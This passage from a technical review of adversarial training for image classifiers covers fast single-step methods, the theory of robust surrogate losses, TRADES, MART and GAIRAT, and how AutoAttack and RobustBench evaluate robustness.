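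Teymourian and colleagues kept SORA's own parameters fixed across six datasets and four main architectures, which is a fair test of a method meant to save computation. They claim that SORA consistently matches or surpasses the best single-step methods, but their detailed results include exceptions. With WideResNet-28 on Tiny ImageNet, SORA had 14.31% accuracy and N-FGSM had 16.58%. With SENet-18 on PathMNIST, SORA had 34.76% and ELLE had 39.88%, although SORA's results varied widely between runs.

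### Loss smoothing for sparse attacks

Attacks that change a few pixels by any amount are harder to train against. Zhong and colleagues report that PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with 20 pixels changed, reaches 36.2% accuracy after adversarial training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% after training with a single-step attack.

They attribute the difficulty to how the loss varies with the weights, whereas the penalties above concern how it varies with the pixels. After a small weight update, the most harmful perturbation may involve entirely different pixels. The gradient for the weights can then jump, by an amount that may grow with the distance between the old and new perturbations. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8, no pixel value can differ by more than 16 between two allowed perturbations, but under a sparse budget a pixel can go from unchanged to fully black or white.

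Zhong and colleagues use two kinds of smoothing. One mixes the clean and attacked losses:

(1 − α) CE(x, y) + α · max over x′ of CE(x′, y)

This reduces the jump because only the attacked part contributes the distance between perturbations. The other replaces the one-hot target with soft labels, either an average of the network's past predictions or, as in TRADES, its current prediction on the clean image. They also add noise, as N-FGSM does.

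The mixed loss alone left single-step training at 2.6% accuracy, so it did not prevent collapse. Soft labels from past predictions raised accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, and a TRADES-style loss, which combines soft labels with a mixed objective, raised it to 31.0%. Combining the TRADES-style loss with past predictions and noise raised it to 63.0%. With the same additions, 20-step training reached 65.5%, which is 2.5 points higher, but took more than five hours instead of 50 minutes. Zhong and colleagues measured these accuracies with an ensemble of sparse attacks, so the improvement doesn't depend on testing with a weak attack.

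### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Most of these experiments start from random weights, but Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, started from a Swin transformer that others had trained adversarially and fine-tuned it on new datasets with plain FGSM. FGSM fine-tuning trailed seven-step PGD fine-tuning by an average of 0.39 points across the datasets at a budget of 4 and 1.39 points at a budget of 8, and it took about a quarter of the time.

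They tested larger budgets on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. When they trained all the weights, FGSM trailed PGD by 0.3 points at a budget of 8, 3.2 at 12 and 10.0 at 16, where catastrophic overfitting had become a serious problem. When they trained only the final layer, they saw no catastrophic overfitting even at a budget of 32, although FGSM still trailed by 5.9 points. This fits the explanation based on lost linearity, because a network whose earlier layers are fixed can bend its loss surface much less. The remaining gap comes from FGSM being the weaker attack.

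GradAlign brought no benefit here, probably because there was little non-linearity left for its penalty to correct. At a budget of 8, its robust accuracy averaged 53.68% over four ways of fine-tuning, the same as for plain FGSM, and it took 51% longer.

These results are peak accuracies under ten-step PGD, so a stronger attack could change the comparison. In the control experiment, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from random weights with FGSM at a budget of 8, and its PGD accuracy ended near zero. That network differed from the Swin transformer in both architecture and starting weights, so the result can't be attributed to the starting weights alone. The time saving applies only to the fine-tuning, because the robust starting network first had to be adversarially trained.

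## Comparisons of losses in multi-step adversarial training

A network trained on multi-step attacks can't lower its loss just by making a single gradient step a weak attack, so multi-step training is a better setting for comparing the robustness that different losses give. Some losses have a theoretical guarantee that cross-entropy lacks, but the losses in common use don't have it either. In experiments that vary only the loss, robust accuracy usually changes by one or two percentage points.

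### Calibrated and consistent losses

Robust error is the share of images that the classifier mislabels under at least one allowed change. It is hard to minimise directly because each image counts as 0 or 1, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore minimises a smoother function, called a surrogate loss. Most of the theory covers two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of a single score f(x). A margin loss φ(α) depends only on α = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. For example, two-class cross-entropy is φ(α) = log(1 + e^−α).

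A surrogate loss is consistent if the error always approaches its lowest possible value when the average loss does. Calibration is the same property at a single input, given the probability that its label is +1. Without an attacker, a convex margin loss (one whose curve never bends downwards) is both consistent and calibrated if it slopes downwards at zero. Examples include cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

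*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) shows that no convex margin loss is calibrated for robust error on linear models. If the weights have length 1 and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of γ, the attacker can lower y·f(x) by γ, so any score between −γ and γ is vulnerable whichever label is true. For an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, a score outside this band is wrong half the time, while a score inside it is always wrong under attack. A good surrogate should therefore penalise scores near zero. But the average cross-entropy at this input is 0.69 for a score of 0 and 0.81 for a score of 1, so minimising cross-entropy pushes the score towards zero, where it is most vulnerable. Every convex loss φ has this flaw, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never lower than φ(0).

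Some non-convex losses do better. The shifted ramp loss is (1 − α + β)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1. With a shift of β = 0.6, its average at the ambiguous input is 0.8 for a score of 0 and 0.65 for a score of 1, so minimizing it pushes the score out of the band. The shift is essential because with β = 0 the average is ½ for every score, and minimizing it no longer has this effect. Bao and colleagues point out that the unshifted ramp and sigmoid losses are robust to wrong training labels but are not calibrated for adversarial error. Designing a loss for noisy labels therefore does not guarantee adversarial robustness.

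In a simulated example with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of the points close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable, compared with 1.2% under the ramp loss. However, the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unperturbed points.

### When the guarantee fails and when it returns

Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and the corrected version of Bao and colleagues' paper withdraws the claim. Awasthi and colleagues also extended the negative results to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and to convex losses maximised over the attacker's budget, the form that adversarial training uses. They prove that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is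 consistent for robust error. Certain ramp losses are consistent under further conditions, mainly that some classifier in the chosen family attains the lowest possible surrogate loss.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, drop the restriction to a family and let the classifier be any measurable function. They then find an exact condition. A loss maximised over the budget is consistent for every data distribution if and only if

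the lowest value of [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2 over all α is below φ(0)

Minimising a convex loss under attack does not guarantee the lowest possible robust error. For example, suppose both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker's budget is large enough to move any point in the ball to any other. The best possible robust error is 50%, which a constant answer achieves. A classifier that scores the centre 0.01 and every other point −0.01 has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the robust error stays at 100%.

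The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), equals 1 at a score of α = 0, but its average over scores of ρ and −ρ is ½. Near-zero scores therefore keep the loss far above its minimum, and training can lower it by moving away from them.

The example is artificial because the two classes are indistinguishable and the budget covers the whole ball. Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that, for data with a probability density, convex losses such as cross-entropy are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Equivalently, some optimal attack leaves no region of positive probability where both classes are equally likely. Bao and colleagues similarly find that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if one class is more likely than the other by a fixed amount at every input.

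Frank also bounds how quickly robust error falls as the surrogate falls. The simplest case is data on which some classifier has no robust errors at all:

robust error ≤ (average worst-case loss) / φ(0)

Under cross-entropy, φ(0) is 0.693, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 would limit the robust error to about 10%. The same inequality holds with ten classes, since a cross-entropy below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves more general bounds for several classes and restricted families of classifiers. These bounds cover a group of losses that includes cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy, and smoothed versions designed for attacked inputs. They contain an extra term that depends on the loss and the family of classifiers.

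### The lowest loss any classifier could reach

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, ask how low the worst-case loss could go on a given set of pictures if the classifier could be any function. For cross-entropy, the answer is the minimum average of −log ψ(x), where ψ(x) is the probability that the classifier can guarantee for the true class of picture x under attack. Finding this minimum is a convex optimisation problem with one kind of constraint. If an attacker can turn several pictures, each from a different class, into the same picture, their ψ values can add up to at most 1, because the class probabilities for that shared picture add up to 1.

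Suppose an attack can turn one picture of a cat into the same image as either of two pictures of dogs. If the classifier gives the cat's correct class a worst-case probability of c, it can give each dog's correct class at most 1 − c. The average cross-entropy is lowest at c = 1/3, where it is 0.64, and no network can do better on these three pictures. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^r)/r, where p is the probability of the correct class, is lowest at c = 0.2 when r = ½. When r = 1, the loss is 1 − p, and c falls to 0. With all three losses, the classifier gets both dogs right under attack and the cat wrong, so the robust error is one third. In this example, the loss affects how confident the classifier is on the shared images, but not which class it chooses.

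García Trillos and García Trillos prove this pattern for the family of losses that runs from 1 − p to cross-entropy and beyond. The optimal classifier may give a class zero probability if the loss is finite at zero, but not if the loss grows without limit. Their earlier methods covered only the 1 − p loss, and the new ones give tighter lower bounds for networks trained with cross-entropy.

### Why the theory doesn't rank losses on CIFAR-10

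These lower bounds are above zero only when pictures of different classes have overlapping allowed sets, which seems not to happen in CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that its training pictures of different classes are at least 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while two budgets of 0.031 add up to only 0.062. Some function therefore labels every training picture correctly throughout its allowed set, and the lower bound for cross-entropy on the training set is zero. The inequality for error-free data also applies, so the convexity of cross-entropy doesn't prevent robustness on those pictures.

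The consistency theorems assume conditions that adversarial training doesn't meet in practice. A real network can't represent every function, and its optimiser stops well short of the minimum. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the training loss is below the true worst-case loss that the theorems require. Generalising to new images may be the hardest problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that robust error on test images often starts to rise midway through adversarial training while the training loss keeps falling, an effect known as robust overfitting. Consistency describes what happens as the loss on the true distribution of images approaches its minimum, so it can't be used to determine which loss overfits less on 50,000 examples.

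### TRADES and its two kinds of error

TRADES also starts from surrogate theory, but it divides the problem differently. A picture counts as a robust error either because the classifier already mislabels the clean version, or because it labels the clean version correctly and some allowed change crosses the decision boundary. Hence

robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the TRADES network in Croce and Hein's tests, clean error was 15.1% and boundary error at least 31.8%.

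The clean error has a familiar surrogate, φ(y·f(x)). For the boundary error, note that a change from x to x′ crosses the boundary only if f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so that f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. If φ is decreasing and equals 1 at zero, φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is then at least 1. The average of its maximum over x′ is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues combined the two parts into a training objective:

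average of φ(y·f(x)) + average of max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

The multi-class version replaces the first term with cross-entropy and the second with the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs, and it uses β in place of 1/λ. This gives the formula from the beginning of the report. The extension to many classes is a heuristic, since the proof covers only two classes.

The proof gives an upper bound on robust error, which is a weaker result than consistency because the classifier with the lowest TRADES loss may not have the lowest robust error. Bao and colleagues note that one term of the bound needs numerical approximation. PGD approximates this term during training, but if it misses the worst x′, the computed value is not guaranteed to bound the robust error.

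### MART, GAIRAT and the KL losses

The second TRADES term doesn't use the label. If the network confidently calls a clean cat a dog, the term rewards it for calling every attacked version a dog as well. MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats such pictures differently:

−log p(y | x′) − log(1 − max over i ≠ y of p(i | x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p(y | x))

Minimizing the first two terms of the MART loss raises the probability of the true class for the attacked picture x′ and lowers that of the most likely wrong class. The last factor gives the KL term more weight when the clean picture has a low probability for its true class. For the cat picture, whose logits change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3 under attack, the KL divergence is 0.19. With both β and λ set to 6, the TRADES loss is 1.54, of which the KL term contributes 1.13. The MART loss is 2.07, of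 which the KL term contributes 0.38, because the network gives the clean picture a probability of 0.665 for the cat class.

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, keeps cross-entropy on attacked pictures and changes how much each picture counts. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues let κ be the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network, out of a maximum of K, and set the weight to

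ω = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

The weights are then rescaled within each batch. With λ = 0, an image that is misclassified before the attack starts has a weight of almost 1, and one that becomes misclassified after half the steps has a weight of ½. An image that is still classified correctly after all K steps has a weight of 0.00005. This weighting is meant to focus the network's limited capacity on images near the decision boundary, but it risks almost ignoring images that are safe for the moment.

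Jiequan Cui and colleagues looked inside the KL term itself in 2023. Write p and q for the clean and attacked probabilities, and z and z′ for the two sets of logits. The gradient that KL(p ‖ q) sends to the attacked logits is q − p, the same as for cross-entropy with p as a soft label. The gradient it sends to the clean logits equals that of

¼ Σⱼ Σₖ p(j) p(k) [(z(j) − z(k)) − (z′(j) − z′(k))]²

if the products p(j)p(k) and the attacked logits count as constants. The KL divergence thus acts on the weights as a soft-label cross-entropy plus a weighted squared error between logit differences. This is the decoupled KL loss, and with equal weights on its parts it trains a network exactly as the ordinary KL divergence does.

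The improved KL loss passes the squared error's gradient to the attacked logits as well as the clean ones. It also replaces the error's weights, which are the products p(j)p(k) for a single image, with averages over that image's class, so an image that the network gets badly wrong has less influence on its own weights.

### Holding everything but the loss fixed

In Croce and Hein's tests, the TRADES network kept 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with cross-entropy, kept 44.04%. The loss may not explain this gap, because other choices moved robust accuracy by more than nine points among networks trained with plain cross-entropy on adversarial images made with PGD. In the same tests, one such network from Logan Engstrom and others kept 49.25%, and another from Rice, Wong and Kolter kept 53.42%, slightly more than TRADES. The network from Rice,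 Wong and Kolter was wider, and its training stopped before robust overfitting set in.

Tianyu Pang and others found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) that published methods used inconsistent basic settings. They also found that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty on large weights, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points, a larger difference than most of the improvements claimed for new losses.

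Sven Gowal and colleagues compared the losses in a common setup in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020). TRADES did better than plain cross-entropy when both used early stopping. The researchers used 40-step PGD on held-out images to decide when to stop training, but evaluated the final networks with stronger attacks, including AutoAttack.

The controlled comparisons in earlier sections also suggest small effects. With multi-step training, the quadratic upper bound loss gained less than two points, and guided complement entropy and logit pairing made almost no difference. A gain of one or two points may well be real, but establishing it requires repeated training runs and a baseline tuned just as carefully.

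### Data, model size and loss

Additional training images have a larger effect than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.88% with it.

Later progress can be roughly divided using results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The first three networks in the table all use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture.

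| Work | Main change | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and others, 2021 | One million generated pictures | 60.73% |
| Zekai Wang and others, 2023 | 20 million pictures from a better generator | 67.31% |
| Cui and others, 2023 | Improved KL loss, also with generated pictures | 67.73% |
| Zekai Wang and others, 2023 | Larger network, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |

Robust accuracy rises 6.6 points from the first row to the second with the same TRADES loss, though training was also longer. The larger network adds 3.4 points. The improved KL loss adds 0.4 and lowers clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.16%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% without a new loss, by fitting scaling laws to decide how to divide computation between network size and generated data. None of these networks reaches its accuracy because of the loss alone, and the improved KL loss might matter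 more with less data. Still, the table clearly shows that most of the progress came from changes other than the loss.

Researchers continue to modify the output layer as well as the loss. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) takes other researchers' adversarially trained networks and replaces their final layer with one that compares ℓ2 distances to class prototypes. Wang argues that a small change in the features alters a distance by a smaller percentage than it alters an ordinary logit. But a prediction depends on the difference between two classes' scores, which can be small relative to the scores themselves. If an image's features lie at distances of 10.0 and 10.1 from two prototypes, increasing the smaller distance by 1% makes them equal.

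Choosing the nearest of several fixed prototypes is the same decision rule as an ordinary linear layer, because the squared distance ‖φ(x) − w‖² expands to ‖φ(x)‖² − 2φ(x)·w + ‖w‖², and the first term is identical for every class. Any gain from fixed prototypes must therefore come from how the network was trained or how well the attack works. In Wang's final design, the prototypes instead depend partly on the predictions for the other images in the batch, through a step that jumps abruptly from one class to another. Wang acknowledges that this makes standard gradient attacks ineffective and would give a false sense of security. The paper therefore proposes attacking several substitute networks, including the original one, and keeping the worst result. This is sensible, but images made on substitutes still give only an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the combined system.

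### High PGD accuracy, low AutoAttack accuracy

Adversarial training doesn't prevent the failures seen in networks trained on clean images. Feature scattering, which Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang proposed in 2019, perturbs a whole batch together, without using the labels, to move its features as far as possible from those of the clean batch. The network then trains on the perturbed batch with smoothed labels. Three related methods also aimed to keep accuracy on clean images high. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs both images and labels, and adversarial interpolation moves an example's image and label towards those of another example. Sensible adversarial learning keeps the training attack from pushing an image past the decision boundary of an ideal classifier.

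The table gives Croce and Hein's results for these methods on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES. For comparison, it also includes max-margin training, which gives each image its own budget. The cross-entropy and DLR columns show results against APGD, the improved version of PGD.

| Training method | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
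|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Max-margin | 84.36% | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
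| Sensible | 91.51% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral, first network | 92.80% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second network | 92.82% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

Feature scattering is 9 points more accurate than TRADES under the cross-entropy attack but 16 points less accurate under AutoAttack. An evaluation that used only cross-entropy would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order, even with 100 steps of a well-tuned attack. When robust error is split into clean error and boundary error, as in TRADES, feature scattering lowers clean error to 10.0% but has a boundary error of at least 53.3%.

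The columns also show which attacks found the adversarial images that the cross-entropy attack missed. For feature scattering, replacing cross-entropy with untargeted DLR lowers accuracy by 15.5 points, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowers it by another 11.7. The rest of AutoAttack lowers it by only 0.7 more. For the networks of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, targeting lowers accuracy by less than two points. A large drop from targeting means that the wrong class that looks closest at the clean image is often not the one the attacker can reach.

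The black-box Square Attack also beat the cross-entropy attack on the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and second bilateral networks, which is one of the warning signs described earlier. It did not do so on the sensible network or the first bilateral network.

Underflow is an unlikely cause where training smooths the labels, since smoothed labels keep the logits close together. The gradient formula suggests another explanation. A network that fits smoothed labels gives all nine wrong classes nearly the same probability, so the cross-entropy attack adds up nine directions with nearly equal weights. If each class requires changes to different pixels, the combined step moves the image slightly towards all of them and may reach none. Attacking one class at a time avoids this problem. Smoothed labels can't fully explain the results, though, because max-margin training leaves the labels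 unchanged and still loses 8.5 points to targeting. Feature scattering and bilateral training also compute their training attacks in a single step, which carries its own risks.

### Imbalanced gradients and the re-test of GAIRAT

An attack that uses the margin loss can move in the wrong direction, even though the loss involves only one rival class. *Imbalanced Gradients* attributes this to the loss's two terms, the rival's logit and the negated logit of the true class. If one term has a much steeper gradient at the start, it determines the attack's direction, even when that term soon levels off.

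Suppose an attack can change one pixel in an image of a cat by δ, between −1 and 1. The cat logit is 1.2 − 2δ. The dog logit is −3δ for δ between −0.2 and 0.1, and constant beyond those points. At δ = 0, the cat logit leads by 1.2. Lowering δ raises the dog logit at a rate of 3 and the cat logit at a rate of 2, so an attack that minimizes the margin between them lowers δ. At δ = −0.2 the dog logit stops rising, with the cat logit still ahead by 1.0. Below that point the margin grows again, so the gradient pushes δ back up and the attack stays near −0.2. An attack that only minimizes the cat logit raises δ instead. It reaches δ = 1, where the cat logit is −0.8 and the dog logit is −0.3, so the classifier is wrong.

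More steps don't help the first attack, and switching to cross-entropy wouldn't either, because with a single rival class its gradient points in the same direction as the margin's. *Imbalanced Gradients* proposes following only one part of the margin for the early steps, then switching to the whole margin. The paper also finds that label smoothing readily produces such imbalances, which is consistent with the table above. A random start above 0.1 would also work in this example, but with thousands of pixels, a random start is much less likely to be favourable in enough of them at once.

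In 2021, Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues re-tested GAIRAT with a PGD attack that multiplied the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the cross-entropy. This scaling leaves every prediction unchanged, but accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 44% for the network trained only on CIFAR-10. They attribute the weakness to GAIRAT's reweighting, which biases the network towards some images by rescaling their loss.

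The Atzmon network in the earlier tests had very large logits, and dividing them exposed its weakness. Here, multiplying the logits exposed the weakness, which suggests that they were too close together for cross-entropy to single out the strongest rival class. A weighting scheme that almost ignores currently safe images does little to keep their logits apart, so it can weaken a PGD attack on cross-entropy without making those images any safer.

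## Protocols for comparing training losses

Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues exposed GAIRAT's weakness by rescaling its logits, a step that another evaluator might not have thought of. AutoAttack removes many such choices by running four attacks with fixed settings, so two researchers who test the same network should get nearly the same robust accuracy. That figure is still an upper bound, so a fair comparison of two losses also needs attacks designed for the classifiers under test. It also requires equal care in training both classifiers.

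### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies from network to network. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein developed for AutoAttack, needs only a number of steps. For an ℓ∞ budget, it computes an ordinary PGD step of size η and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

u = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(u − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The algorithm starts with η at twice the budget, enough to move a pixel from one side of the cube to the other. It can then halve η at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if it left η unchanged at the last checkpoint and has found no higher loss since, which stops the attack from cycling between the same few points. After each halving, it resumes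 from the best point found so far.

With a budget of 8, the step size η starts at 16. If 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the success rate is 68%, so η falls to 8. If η halves at every checkpoint through step 93, it falls to 0.125. The attack thus moves from a coarse search of the whole cube to a fine search around the best point it has found.

The checkpoints scale with the length of the run. A 1,000-step run keeps its first step size for 220 steps, so its result after 100 steps differs from that of a 100-step run. To find out whether more steps would help, an evaluator has to start a new, longer run.

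Croce and Hein also ran six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes on the 43 networks they had used to compare attack losses. With DLR as the attack loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 35 networks. It left accuracy an average of 1.9 points lower than the fixed version that won most often; with cross-entropy, the difference was 0.8 points. The step size therefore mattered less than the choice between those two losses.

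### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack begins with one run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. It then runs Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean picture. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they leave out 990. For a target class t, the loss is

−[z(y) − z(t)] / [z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2]

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Untargeted DLR divides by z₁ − z₃. With that denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the true class came first and the target came third, so it would have no gradient to follow. Including the fourth logit solves this problem, but it means that the loss needs at least four classes.

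The third attack, FAB, repeatedly treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it while staying close to the original. AutoAttack counts FAB as successful if its change to the image is within the budget.

Square Attack is the only one of the four that uses no gradients. It changes the pixels in randomly placed squares and keeps any change that moves the classifier's scores closer to a misclassification.

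The table covers 49 networks. It gives the settings, the number of networks on which each attack alone reduced accuracy below what the original paper reported, and each attack's largest shortfall against the strongest of the four attacks.

| Attack | Search per picture | Below reported accuracy | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
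| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

Square Attack succeeded least often overall, but it reduced accuracy below the reported value on all nine MNIST networks. Each of the other three attacks also failed badly on at least one network where another attack succeeded, although the targeted DLR attack's failures were much milder.

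AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, since an attacker could choose a different method for each picture. Taking the lowest of the four accuracies would be less strict. On the first bilateral network from the previous section, 31.19% of pictures survived FAB, the strongest single attack, but only 29.35% survived all four, so at least 1.8% survived FAB but not another attack.

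### What AutoAttack found and what it missed

Croce and Hein's first evaluation covered 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The exception was a network from Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. Qin and colleagues used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may partly come from the choice of images.

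For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They tested nine combinations of defense and budget. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, verification guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Most networks in comparisons of training losses have no such lower bound.

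AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate a network's robustness. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the picture change the output abruptly. AutoAttack's standard settings left one such network with 18.50% accuracy, but the search was too short. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

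### RobustBench

RobustBench publishes many of the networks on its leaderboard as well as their results. To enter, a classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. It must also always give the same output for the same input and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they have provable guarantees.

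Most networks trained with alternative losses satisfy these rules, because changing the loss usually still produces an ordinary deterministic classifier. But a network can satisfy all three rules and still mask gradients. For example, very large logits can cause an attack on cross-entropy to fail.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack by someone else. It also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. The two accuracy figures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method. In April 2026, a 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks, with 73.71%. The second entry was the same network with MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations of the features around their average. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack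 but only 73.10% under Auto-PGD with BPDA, an attack designed for MeanSparse. BPDA replaces a part that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. MeanSparse appeared to add 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but under the attack designed for it, the network was 0.6 points below the original.

The same happened on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network with 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, while the network it builds on has 42.66%. In both cases, AutoAttack overestimated accuracy by more than the gain that many papers claim for a new loss.

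The leading entries on both lists date from 2023 and 2024, and work on RobustBench's code seems to have slowed. In late August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the code's last change as 31 March.

### Attacks made by hand and fixed suites

Carlini and colleagues argued for adaptive attacks in their 2019 guidelines, because a defense can withstand a fixed attack without being more robust. Their checklist includes stating a precise threat model, adapting attacks to the defense, and showing that those attacks have converged. They also recommend running gradient-free attacks, plotting accuracy against perturbation budget, and releasing code and trained networks.

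By 2020 most researchers accepted that defenses should be tested with adaptive attacks, but they found this hard to do. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they examined. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

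Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack thirteen defenses. For each one, they read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the defense might fail, and tested it with the simplest attack they could. They added complexity only when that attack failed, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working. When a defense relies on the classifier's features, for example, an attacker can try to reproduce the features of a real picture from another class. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

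Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines overestimated robustness, so they wanted a test that needs no tuning and doesn't depend on who runs it. Without such a test, a researcher who spends a week attacking the cross-entropy network and an afternoon attacking the network trained with the new loss will probably overstate the new loss's advantage, even without meaning to.

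However, using the same attack on both networks can still favour one of them, as the cross-entropy attack favoured MMC. The sensible compromise is to test both networks with AutoAttack and with the best attacks anyone can design for either one. RobustBench likewise describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

### Automated signs of attack failure

Some of an expert's checks can run automatically during an attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Maura Pintor and colleagues proposed six, each with a suggested remedy. The first detects missing or zero gradients, for which they suggest a smooth substitute. The second detects predictions that change between runs because the classifier is randomized. Another, called silent success, detects attacks that find an adversarial image but return a later one that the classifier gets right, as in the earlier one-dimensional example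 with steps of 0.4.

The remaining indicators detect attacks that stop while the loss is still improving, adversarial images that fool a substitute network but not the target, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the perturbation.

These checks are more useful than a list of final accuracies because they help identify the cause of a failure. But as with the five warning signs, finding no problems doesn't show that an attack has found the worst case.

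### Curves instead of a single budget

AutoAttack and RobustBench test each network at one perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that a single budget can give an unstable ranking, and propose comparing curves of robust accuracy against budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so one search per image covers every budget.

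Suppose a classifier gets one of five pictures wrong before any attack, and an attack fools it on the other four with changes of 3, 6, 10 and 14. Robust accuracy is then at most 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 4, 40% at 8, 20% at 12 and 0% at 16. Better attacks find smaller changes, which can only lower these upper bounds.

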